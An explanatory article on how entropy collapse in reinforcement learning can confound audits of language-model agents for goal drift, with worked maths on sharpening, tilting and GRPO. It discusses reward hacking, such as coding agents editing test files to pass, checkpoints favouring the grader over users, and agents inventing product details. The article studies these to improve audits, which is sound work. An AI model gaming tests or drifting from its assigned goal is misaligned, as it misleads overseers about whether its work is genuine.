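# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning as a confound when auditing language-model agents for goal drift

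## What do auditors compare when they compare two checkpoints?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which an algorithm scores a language model's attempts at a task and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. During this stage, the randomness of the model's outputs can fall sharply and stay low, which is called entropy collapse. A goal-drift audit tests whether an AI agent's behaviour has moved away from its assigned goal, where an agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. If a newer version of an agent misbehaves more often than an older one, it may have acquired a different goal, or it may be acting on the same inclinations with less randomness. Entropy collapse can therefore confound the audit, because it is a rival explanation for the change in behaviour.

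The two versions are usually checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) saved at different points in training. Nobody can yet identify a model's goals from its weights with confidence, so auditors mostly measure behaviour. They give both checkpoints the same tasks, run each task many times and record how often some action occurs. That frequency can change a great deal during ordinary training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight model, describes how the checkpoint just before reinforcement learning already predicted which alignment-relevant behaviours the model would show, but the frequency of those behaviours could change dramatically afterwards.

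### From tokens to actions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For the text so far, the context, it computes a raw score or logit for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the sampling temperature. Software draws the next token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the step.

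*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) includes a toy example small enough to check by hand. The context is "The dog chased", and the vocabulary has three tokens, "cat", "ball" and "car", with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The table below shows the results at three temperatures and adds two columns, which the next few paragraphs explain.

| T | cat | ball | car | Entropy | Log-odds, cat against ball |
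|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.864 | 0.117 | 0.019 | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.099 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.304 | 0.194 | 1.03 | 0.5 |

"Cat" is the most likely token at every temperature, and changing the temperature changes only the size of its lead. At T = 0, the software always picks the token with the highest logit (*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, 2025). Whoever runs the model normally chooses T, but Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

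An agent's actions also come from sampled tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the agent as a loop. The model receives the goal, the conversation, any retrieved documents and the list of available tools as one long context, and generates a sequence of tokens. Ordinary software parses the sequence into an action, such as a database lookup or a refund. The outside system returns a result, which goes into the agent's state for the next round. In the paper's customer-support example, the same message can lead to a clarifying question in one run, an account check in another and an escalation to a human in a third. A single sampled token can make two runs diverge, since everything generated later depends on it. Runs can also differ because live databases change between them and because the way a provider batches requests can slightly alter the token probabilities. So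 a finding that an agent takes some action in 60% of runs describes a checkpoint, a temperature and an environment together.

### Entropy and log-odds

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. For one context it is

H = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i)

With natural logarithms, the toy distribution has an entropy of 0.85 at T = 1. The maximum for three tokens is log 3, or about 1.10, when all three are equally likely, and the minimum is zero, when one token has probability 1. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible next token or action a probability in each context. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines policy entropy as the average of H over the tokens of many responses to many prompts. In one of the paper's runs, it fell from about 0.25 almost to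 zero. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition and observes that an estimate made on training prompts carries over well to unseen ones, which helps an auditor who has only the training logs.

Policy entropy does not indicate which token is likely. A model that is certain to cheat on a test can have the same entropy as one that is certain not to. An auditor therefore needs a second quantity that measures which behavior is more likely.

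That quantity is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two alternatives. It is zero when they are equally likely, positive when the first is more likely, and negative when the second is. In the toy case at T = 1, the log-odds of "cat" against "ball" are log(0.659/0.242), or 1.0, which is the difference between the two logits. Temperature divides the log-odds of every pair of tokens by T.

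Log-odds also measure how far a behaviour has moved more fairly than probabilities do. Adding 0.405 to the log-odds raises a behaviour's probability from 50% to 60%, but from 90% to only about 93%.

According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), inference software typically reports token probabilities computed at temperature T = 1, even if it sampled the tokens at another temperature. An auditor who compares these probabilities with action counts from runs at T = 0.6 is therefore comparing two different distributions.

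### How reward changes a policy

Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already had a good deal of training. The model's state at that point is the reference policy. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) divides this late part of training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model form, and preference tuning teaches it taste using a learned judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on the answer. Most research on entropy collapse concerns this third kind.

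Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, turns rewards into changes in behaviour by comparing several attempts by the model at the same prompt. The program scores each attempt, and the algorithm calculates the attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts at repairing a bug pass the tests and score 1, while the other 6 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

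Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If one of the two successful attempts passed only because the agent had edited the test file, the tokens that made the edit receive +1.73, the same as the tokens in a genuine repair.

### Drift within a run and drift between checkpoints

Researchers use "goal drift" for two different things. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied drift within one long run. They told agents managing a simulated stock portfolio to pursue a goal such as minimising carbon emissions, then sent them news articles and stakeholder e-mails that pushed towards profit. The weights stayed fixed while the context grew, to more than 100,000 tokens in the longest tests. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree.

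Auditors looking for drift between checkpoints keep the tasks the same while the weights change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compared checkpoints in this way, using a single reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. They led each checkpoint to believe that its grader, the process that scores its outputs, wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and then observed whose preference it followed. On their coding tasks, the difference in log-odds moved, on average, towards the grader as training went on.

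### One rise, three explanations

A hypothetical example shows why such a trend needs interpreting. An auditor asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the agent can also take a shortcut by editing the failing test. An early checkpoint takes the shortcut in 60% of runs and a late one in 77%, over enough runs to rule out chance. This looks like a learned preference for cheating.

Expressed as odds, the early checkpoint's 60 to 40 split is 1.5, and the late checkpoint's rate (77.1% before rounding) is 3.375, which is 1.5 cubed. Cubing the odds triples the log-odds, from 0.405 to 1.216. If a single token determined the choice, the auditor could have raised the early checkpoint's rate to 77% without further training, by lowering the temperature from 1 to one third.

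This kind of change is called sharpening. It multiplies all of a policy's log-odds by the same factor k, greater than 1, as sampling at a lower temperature would. In the example, k is 3. Sharpening makes actions the policy takes more than half the time more frequent, and actions it takes less than half the time rarer. With k = 3, another action that the early checkpoint took in 40% of runs would drop to 23%, while an even split would stay even. For actions that span many tokens, the comparison to temperature is only approximate, because softmax renormalizes the probabilities at every token and because many different texts can count as the same action.

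Exponential tilting would account for the rise in another way. Designers of reinforcement learning often add a penalty for straying from the reference policy, so that training maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, restate the known solution to that problem:

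trained policy(y) ∝ reference policy(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

A smaller β gives the same reward more weight. The trained policy's log-odds between two actions equal the reference policy's log-odds plus the difference between the actions' rewards divided by β. Suppose the reference policy took the shortcut in 40% of runs (log-odds of −0.405), and the early checkpoint's reward term added 0.811, raising the rate to 60%. Halving β while keeping the reward unchanged doubles that term to 1.622, so the late checkpoint takes the shortcut in 77% of runs.

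In principle, auditors can distinguish sharpening from tilting by looking at choices that don't affect the reward. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that tilting preserves the ratio between two outputs that earn equal reward. Suppose an agent names a variable "count" rather than "total" in 60% of runs, and both names earn the same reward. Tilting with a smaller β leaves that rate at 60%, while sharpening with k = 3 raises it to 77%, along with the rate of the shortcut.

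*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines both operations in one formula, where an exponent sharpens the reference policy and a separate factor tilts it. Both can happen at once. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so it grows as the reward gains weight.)

Real training fits the tilting formula only loosely. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes tilting as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with such a penalty. Nicolicioiu and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not always include the penalty, but defend the formula because training starts at the reference policy and rarely runs long enough to move far from it. In a run without the penalty, nobody sets β, so it only describes how far the reward has moved the policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when a model cannot represent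 the ideal tilted policy exactly, a small β can push training towards a policy that concentrates on ever fewer correct outputs. In practice, tilting may therefore narrow the policy somewhat, even among outputs that earn the same reward.

The remaining explanation is an objective change, in which the policy's preferences among outcomes shift in a way that sharpening or a smaller β cannot produce. For example, the late checkpoint might have come to favour passing tests over working code in a way that its earlier leanings and the original reward do not explain. An auditor therefore has to rule out sharpening and tilting as sufficient explanations before claiming an objective change. A single pair of rates cannot do this, since 60% and 77% fit all three explanations equally well, and even unlimited behavioural data cannot reveal everything.

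An agent that edits tests in 77% of runs is worse to use than one that does so in 60%, whether the rise comes from sharpening or from a changed objective. The cause still matters for predicting what the agent will do on untested tasks and for choosing a repair. Raising the sampling temperature may bring the rate back down if the policy has only sharpened, but there is no reason to expect it to restore the old priorities if the objective has changed.

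Auditors can make this comparison more reliable in three ways. With fixed-temperature resampling, they run both checkpoints many times at the same temperature, so that a difference in settings isn't mistaken for a difference in weights. With token log-probability comparison, they read the probabilities each checkpoint assigns to the alternatives instead of estimating them from how often it took each action. With held-out probe tasks, they first use choices unrelated to the audited goal to estimate how much the policy has sharpened, then use choices where two candidate objectives would lead to different actions to look for any change that sharpening doesn't explain.

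## How far does entropy fall during reinforcement learning, and where?

Sharpening lowers a policy's entropy, so an auditor who suspects sharpening should first find out how much entropy the model lost between the two checkpoints. Models trained on mathematics or coding often lose nearly all their entropy, mostly near the start of training, when developers take no steps to preserve it.

### The early drop

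In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding problems. In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling until it was close to zero. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, those shares had reached 94% and 93%.

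Accuracy on separate test problems, R, followed the entropy H closely enough for Cui and colleagues to fit a curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The researchers fitted them to the first 36 training steps of several Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms produced the same curve for the same model. The curve also implies that accuracy cannot exceed b − a, the value it reaches when entropy is zero.

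At low entropies the curve is close to a straight line, so the shares of entropy lost and accuracy gained are similar. For any values of a and b, a policy whose entropy falls from 0.5 to zero would make 78% of its total accuracy gain while losing the first 73% of its entropy.

The fit comes from runs without two common safeguards: a penalty for straying from the reference policy, and an entropy bonus, which is a term in the training objective that favours less certain policies. Cui and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be universal, since other teams saw different patterns with other starting models or with training data from another policy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) lists conflicting findings and asks whether entropy has any direct causal effect on performance.

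A direct test suggests that a model can become more accurate without a lasting loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an entropy bonus that switches on whenever entropy drops below its level before training. Entropy fell at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on a competition mathematics test kept rising and ended higher than in a run whose entropy had collapsed.

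In an unmanaged run, most of the entropy loss occurs between the starting model and step 200, and only about 6% occurs between steps 800 and 2,400. The policy could still have sharpened a lot in that later interval, because the same sharpening lowers entropy less when the policy is already nearly certain. Doubling the log-odds of a two-way choice lowers the entropy by 0.056 when it takes a 60% preference to 69%, but by only 0.008 when it takes a 99.9% preference to 99.9999%. An auditor therefore can't convert a fall in entropy into a sharpening factor without knowing how certain the policy was beforehand.

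### How much depends on the recipe

Small choices in the training set-up can determine whether entropy collapses. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems using many variants of GRPO.

Two of the settings they varied concern off-policy updates and clipping. GRPO collects a batch of attempts and may then adjust the weights several times using that batch. Adjustments after the first are off-policy updates, because the remaining attempts then come from a slightly outdated policy. Clipping keeps these updates from going too far. The algorithm divides each token's new probability by its old one and gives no credit for pushing the ratio beyond set limits, by default 0.8 and 1.2.

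| Training recipe | Final entropy | Mean accuracy on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | about 0.37 | 20.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Lower clipping limit cut to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Upper clipping limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Entropy bonus with a threshold at the starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% |
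| Learning only from better-than-average attempts | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Learning only from worse-than-average attempts | 0.884 | 42.7% |

The final entropies differ by a factor of about 60, while the trained models' accuracies all lie between 42% and 46%. The accuracies come from each run's best checkpoint and the entropies from its end. Two developers could therefore release similarly accurate models, one almost deterministic and the other more random than when it started, and an auditor could not tell from benchmark scores which was which.

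Raising the upper clipping limit preserves entropy because unlikely tokens from successful attempts can keep gaining probability. Extra off-policy updates made entropy fall faster under the default limits and grow faster under the raised limit. Training data also affects entropy. A run on 616 problems, drawn from a few clusters of similar ones, ended with an entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.118 for the full set, and was about as accurate.

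Developers can also hold entropy at a chosen level. *STARE* (2026) reports 5,000-step runs on the same mathematics model. Entropy approached zero within the first 1,000 steps under a GRPO baseline, but stayed near 0.3 under a method that reweights the advantages of individual tokens, and accuracy with that method kept improving until the end. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports holding entropy at a target of 0.8 in a set-up where it collapsed under standard GRPO.

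Attempts to prevent collapse can raise entropy too far, a problem researchers call entropy explosion. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, saw this in an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the raised upper limit. Entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80, and after step 100 it stayed high and unstable while accuracy levelled off. The extra randomness added little variety to the model's reasoning. Early in training, the model's highest-entropy tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 formulaic words such as "so" and "let" had largely replaced them.

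Collapse is common but not inevitable. Neither the algorithm's name nor the number of training steps reliably predicts it, so an auditor has to measure entropy at both checkpoints.

### Which prompts and tokens lose entropy

A single average can also mislead, because entropy falls further on some prompts than on others. Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, then measured its entropy on the text of test prompts as a proportion of its value before training. Entropy fell on both AIME 2024, a mathematics test, and IF-Eval, an instruction-following test, but it fell further on AIME.

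The evidence is thin: it covers one model and one test of each kind, and it concerns question tokens, not answer or action tokens. Still, it limits the use of training logs. Hao and colleagues' finding that such estimates carry over to unseen prompts may not hold in a different domain.

Uneven sharpening could produce a false finding of goal drift. In the earlier example, a coding agent's log-odds tripled and its rate of taking a shortcut rose from 60% to 77%. If the same training multiplied log-odds by only 1.5 on tasks unrelated to coding, an auditor who estimated sharpening from choices about travel bookings would expect the shortcut rate to reach only 65%. The other 12 percentage points would look like a new preference for cheating, although the coding choices had merely sharpened more. Conversely, an auditor who used neutral choices from coding tasks would overestimate sharpening when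 the agent writes e-mails, and could miss a real change there. The choices used to estimate sharpening should therefore resemble the audited task in everything except their bearing on the goal.

Entropy can rise at some tokens while the average falls. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that reasons about images. Its average entropy fell between steps 140 and 220, but tokens with an entropy above 6.8, while still rare, became more common. In natural logarithms, 6.8 is the entropy of an even choice among about 900 tokens. A later checkpoint may therefore be more predictable in general but less predictable at a few points, possibly including one where an agent decides whether to take a shortcut.

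### What happens in agents

Most of these measurements come from models that answer a question in a single turn. Entropy changes less consistently in agents, which act over many turns.

Verma's book reports that the entropy of a search agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model fell 63% in 250 training steps, from 0.188 to 0.070. The agent's attempts at each question grew more alike until learning stalled. This is one run by one author, and the book interpolates the curve between the two logged values, so the exact timing of the fall is uncertain.

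Verma then tried to repair the agent over four more versions. An entropy bonus either failed to stop the fall or made the output incoherent, depending on its size. Raising the upper clipping limit only postponed the collapse. The fifth version used Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that blocks updates on a tiny share of the tokens most responsible for the loss of entropy. Entropy then oscillated less and less until it settled. An auditor comparing the first version with the fifth would be comparing a collapsed policy with one deliberately kept more random, so a difference in behaviour might reflect that repair.

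Entropy also collapsed in a much longer task. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that can use up to 75 rounds of tool calls to search the web and inspect images. Entropy declined gradually, then dropped sharply. After that, rewards and test scores stopped improving, and the agent kept repeating a narrow set of research behaviours.

Tai and colleagues argue that small losses of entropy matter more in long tasks, because an early choice determines which later choices the agent faces. Simple arithmetic supports this. If an agent picks its favourite action 95% of the time at each of 75 independent turns, it follows its favourite path throughout in 2% of runs. At 99% per turn, it does so in 47% of runs. An auditor who looks at whole runs would see a large change in behaviour from a shift of four percentage points per decision.

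The team treats a fall in entropy as a collapse only if the outcome score has also stopped improving, since some loss of entropy is normal during learning. When entropy collapsed, they resumed training from the step 20 checkpoint with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. Entropy recovered, and test scores rose above those of the original run. Because they changed both settings together, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the entropy bonus.

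The rescue also makes the checkpoints harder to audit. Step 25 of the final model is on the resumed branch, five steps after the entropy settings changed, and the abandoned branch also continued past step 20. An auditor could not tell this from step numbers alone, so they should ask developers for the branch history as well as the entropy logs.

Other agents show quite different patterns. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained agents on simulated household chores and online shopping. Entropy fell at first, while the models learned to format their tool calls, then surged, subsided and surged again. Li, Im and Li attribute the surges to the similarity between the model's internal representations of successful and failed attempts. Because of this similarity, updates that make failed attempts less likely also make successful ones less likely, which flattens the distribution.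 As the attempts become more varied, this interference fades, training favours the successful ones again and entropy falls until the next surge.

Behaviour changed along with entropy. Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 attempts at various checkpoints and found that repeated sentences and invented product details became much more common during the surges. An auditor who compared a quiet checkpoint with a later one from a surge might conclude that the shopping agent had become dishonest, or that it had reformed if the surge came first. But bad patterns acquired in one surge could also persist and build up over later cycles.

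In some agents, entropy tends to rise. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces and plays web games, whose entropy often increased during training while its rewards improved. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) associates higher entropy with more effective agent training, up to a point beyond which it does harm. It also cites an observation that entropy jumps after tool calls. An agent's reaction to new information, which many audits test, may therefore vary much more than its average entropy suggests.

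### Why accuracy is a poor guide to entropy

Entropy tracks the variety of a model's answers well but their accuracy poorly. Jin and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the variety of wording, where 1 would mean the two always rose and fell together. The correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on the instruction-following test, and was weak on most of the mathematics tests.

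Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found a similar result when they trained models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters with six objectives. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training. When they always chose the most likely token, the GTPO models still solved 61% and 71% of 500 mathematics problems, only slightly fewer than the GRPO models' 64% and 72%. The gap was wider when each model had 64 attempts per problem. The GTPO models then solved 86% and 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 93% for the GRPO models at both sizes.

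The same effect applies to audits for rare misbehaviour. An action with a 5% chance per run has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 64 runs. If training doubles the log-odds against it, its chance per run drops to 0.28%, and its chance of appearing at least once in 64 runs drops to 16%. An audit of the later checkpoint would probably find no misbehaviour, even though the order of the model's preferences had not changed.

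A method that stabilises one model may not stabilise another. Clip-Cov stabilised Verma's search agent, and in this study it had the best average accuracy of the six objectives on the smaller model. On the larger model, its accuracy on the 500 problems fell from 61% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as responses reached the length limit without giving a final answer. The study ran each setting once and used one family of models, so small differences between methods mean little.

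Low entropy also makes a model's confidence less informative. Before training, the model that Jin and colleagues studied generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. After GRPO, both probabilities rose and the gap between them narrowed. The problem was worse in runs where entropy collapsed more severely. A late checkpoint's 99% probability for an action may therefore reflect general overconfidence rather than a strong reason to prefer that action.

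Finally, average entropy can fall without any sharpening, because more attempts succeed. Yu and colleagues found more entropy per token in failed attempts than in successful ones for every model they measured. When they compared the two on the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of 12 cases. Suppose failed attempts have an average entropy of 0.4 and successful ones 0.2. If the success rate rises from 40% to 80%, the overall average falls from 0.32 to 0.24, a drop of a quarter, even if neither group becomes more predictable. Auditors can avoid mistaking this for sharpening by reporting entropy separately for successful and failed attempts.

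## Why do entropy and behaviour rates change together in training?

Entropy and behaviour rates both depend on the probabilities of a model's actions, so a training update that changes those probabilities usually changes both. Entropy tends to fall when training reinforces an action the model already favours, and to rise when it reinforces a rare one. Auditors can use this as a partial test of whether a preference has reversed or only sharpened, because a reversal during training passes through a period of high entropy, while sharpening an existing preference only lowers entropy.

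### From an update to a change in entropy

Cui and colleagues derived the rule for a simplified policy, which has a separate, freely adjustable logit for every action in every context. Take one context, in which action a has probability p(a), and let an update add a small amount δ(a) to each logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. An action gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

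Δp(a) ≈ p(a) × (δ(a) − δ̄)

Here δ̄ is the average of δ(a), weighted by p(a). The entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), then changes by about −Σ Δp(a) log p(a). (Differentiating H also produces the term −Σ Δp(a), but this is zero because the probabilities still add up to 1.) Substituting the first formula into the second gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(a) (δ(a) − δ̄) log p(a) = −Cov(log p, δ)

The covariance is positive when the logits that rise most belong to actions that were already likely.

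The training algorithm determines δ. In natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how far it moves the probabilities and not the weights, each logit changes by the learning rate η times the action's advantage A(a). The result is

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, A)

Ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each logit's change by p(a), so the covariance is between log p and p × A. The extra factor slows the growth of rare actions. In a choice between two actions, it doesn't change whether entropy rises or falls.

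In the earlier toy distribution, "cat" had a probability of 66%, "ball" 24% and "car" 10%, with an entropy of 0.85. By the formula, adding 0.1 to the logit of "cat" lowers the entropy by about 0.028, while adding 0.1 to that of "ball" raises it by about 0.014. Raising a single logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above exp(−H), which is 43% here, and raises entropy if it is below. Lowering a logit has the opposite effect, so punishing a likely token raises entropy.

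A model mostly samples likely tokens. This helps explain why, in Jin and colleagues' comparison of training recipes, entropy collapsed when the model learned only from better-than-average attempts and rose when it learned only from worse-than-average ones.

Cui and colleagues checked the theory on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using GRPO without off-policy updates. They treated each whole response as one action and calculated the covariance across the attempts at each prompt. The covariance followed much the same course as the entropy loss. It was large at first, then shrank but stayed positive. On this account, entropy collapses because the answers a model is already likely to give also tend to be the better ones.

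The two curves match in shape, but in only one model, and the derivation does not account for a real network using the same weights in every context. Still, the covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, which suggests that a policy loses entropy fastest where it already performs well. If so, auditors who estimate sharpening from unrelated choices should also make sure those choices are about as difficult as the audited task.

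### How the same update changes a behaviour's rate

A similar calculation gives the change in a behaviour's frequency. Let z(a) be 1 if an action shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Under natural policy gradient, the frequency changes by Σ Δp(a) z(a), which works out as

Δ(frequency) ≈ η Cov(z, A)

Both formulas include the advantage, which is how far an attempt scores above or below average. A behaviour becomes more common if it tends to occur in attempts that score above average, and entropy falls if the attempts the model is more likely to make tend to score above average.

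In the earlier bug-fixing example, one of the 8 attempts edited the test file and had an advantage of about +1.73. The covariance between editing and advantage is 1.73/8, or about 0.22, so an update with η = 0.1 would raise the editing rate from 12.5% to about 14.7%. If one of the failed attempts, with an advantage of −0.58, had also edited the tests, the covariance would drop to about 0.14, and the editing rate would start at 25% but rise more slowly.

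Evolutionary biologists do similar bookkeeping with the Price equation, which *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) sets out. It divides the change in a population's average trait into two terms:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w Δz]/w̄

Here w is fitness and w̄ is its average. The selection term, on the left, accounts for individuals with the trait leaving more or fewer descendants, and the transmission term accounts for descendants differing from their parents. The paper notes that some forms of policy gradient on a softmax policy behave like this kind of selection, with action values in place of fitness. It also cautions that the Price equation is an accounting identity, so it doesn't predict what fitness or transmission will be.

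Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it because debates about these pressures have relied mainly on qualitative arguments. They tested it on several training pipelines and models.

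A toy model in *Physics of RL* treats the variety of training tasks as one such pressure. It divides attempts into those where the language model reasons about how to earn reward and those where it relies on task-specific know-how. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves faster the more often the language model uses that approach. On a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant if it starts out more successful and the alternative improves slowly, or if both start out equally successful and reward-seeking improves much faster.

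With many tasks, practice on one also helps on others. If reward-seeking is more successful on average than task-specific know-how and carries over to new tasks at least as well, adding tasks makes it more likely to dominate, even if it was rarer at the start. In the simulations, a predictable increase in the number of tasks could offset halving reward-seeking's starting probability, because the boundary between where it dominated and where it didn't was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

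*Physics of RL* presents this as a hypothesis and describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task in one way has no effect on success in the other. A commenter also pointed out that the model doesn't account for any drawbacks, such as the additional reasoning that reward-seeking requires. If reward-seeking only works on top of task-specific skill, it might be more efficient for training to improve that skill than to add the reasoning.

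Transfer between tasks matters for an audit whether or not the hypothesis about reward-seeking is true. A behaviour can become more common on a task where it never earned reward, because it earned reward on other tasks. The covariance formulas would predict no change if applied to that task alone.

### A reversal passes through high entropy

Suppose a coding agent has two options, an honest repair and a shortcut. It takes the shortcut in 10% of runs at first, but the shortcut always earns more. If L is the log-odds of the shortcut and p its probability, the entropy formula becomes

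ΔH ≈ −p(1 − p) × L × ΔL

L starts at −2.2. Increasing L raises entropy while L is negative and lowers it once L is positive. In the table, the odds of the shortcut triple from each row to the next.

| Log-odds of the shortcut | Shortcut rate | Entropy of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 10% | 0.33 |
| −1.1 | 25% | 0.56 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 3.3 | 96% | 0.15 |
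| 4.4 | 99% | 0.07 |

Entropy more than doubles as the policy approaches an even split, then collapses. Sharpening the same starting policy can't produce this path. Sharpening with k = 2 doubles the log-odds from −2.2 to −4.4, which lowers the shortcut rate to 1.2% and entropy to 0.07.

The same holds for any number of actions. Sharpening changes each action's logit in proportion to the action's log-probability, so the covariance in the entropy formula becomes a positive multiple of a variance. A variance is never negative, so sharpening either lowers entropy or leaves it unchanged.

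An auditor should therefore check whether entropy rises and then falls as the behaviour rate crosses 50%. Neither high entropy nor a temporary rise proves much alone. A choice that starts near an even split has high entropy before any sharpening, and a temporary rise could come from an entropy bonus or from the kind of surge that Li and colleagues saw in their household and shopping agents.

A peak of this kind rules out sharpening as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the objective changed. In the example, continued training on one fixed reward was enough to reverse the preference. Under natural policy gradient, n updates add nη times the difference in reward to the log-odds, which is exponential tilting with β = 1/(nη).

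The peak is also easy to miss. Under ordinary policy gradient, the probabilities in a two-way choice change slowly while one option is rare and fastest near an even split, because the log-odds change in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one option. Suppose the shortcut starts at 1% and the auditor has five evenly spaced checkpoints covering its rise to 90%. With small updates and a constant reward difference, the rates at those checkpoints would be about 1%, 1.4%, 2.4%, 7.6% and 90%. Entropy would be higher at each checkpoint than at the one before, and the auditor would miss its peak at 50%, which falls between the last two checkpoints.

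A very large update could skip the intermediate probabilities. The covariance formula holds only for small changes. For a single jump from 10% to 90%, it predicts that entropy rises by 0.87, more than the maximum entropy of a two-way choice. The actual change is zero, since a 10–90 split has the same entropy as a 90–10 split.

Averaging across prompts also hides the peak. Suppose half the test prompts have flipped to a shortcut rate of 98% and the rest are still at 2%. The overall rate is 50%, but the entropy on every prompt, and therefore the average, is only 0.10. If prompts flip at different times, the overall rate can climb smoothly without the average entropy ever coming near 0.69. An auditor who calculated entropy from the pooled 50% rate would get 0.69, even though the agent was nearly certain on every prompt.

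Training logs average over tokens as well. If a 2,000-token attempt contains one decisive token, a rise in entropy from 0.33 to 0.69 at that token adds less than 0.0002 to the attempt's average. The logged average could therefore fall steadily while a preference was reversing. To see the reversal, the auditor has to measure entropy at the decisive token for each prompt, on closely spaced checkpoints.

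### Entropy can fall even with random rewards

Some entropy loss is unrelated to which behaviour earns reward. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy change from an update into one part due to the rewards and one part due to each of the two clipping limits. They studied random rewards, where the advantage is unrelated to the response and symmetric around zero. The reward part is then zero, so to a first approximation only clipping changes the entropy.

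Clipping has this effect because it mostly restrains unlikely tokens. Under the default upper limit, a token gets no further credit once its probability has grown by 20%. A token that starts at 90% can grow by only 11%, so it never reaches the limit, but a token that starts at 1% easily can. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by holding back rare tokens that happen to receive a positive advantage, since their growth would have raised it. The lower limit stops rare tokens from falling further, which keeps entropy up.

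Park and colleagues show that these directions depend on the policy placing most of its probability on a few tokens, as trained language models usually do, so the directions don't hold for every possible policy.

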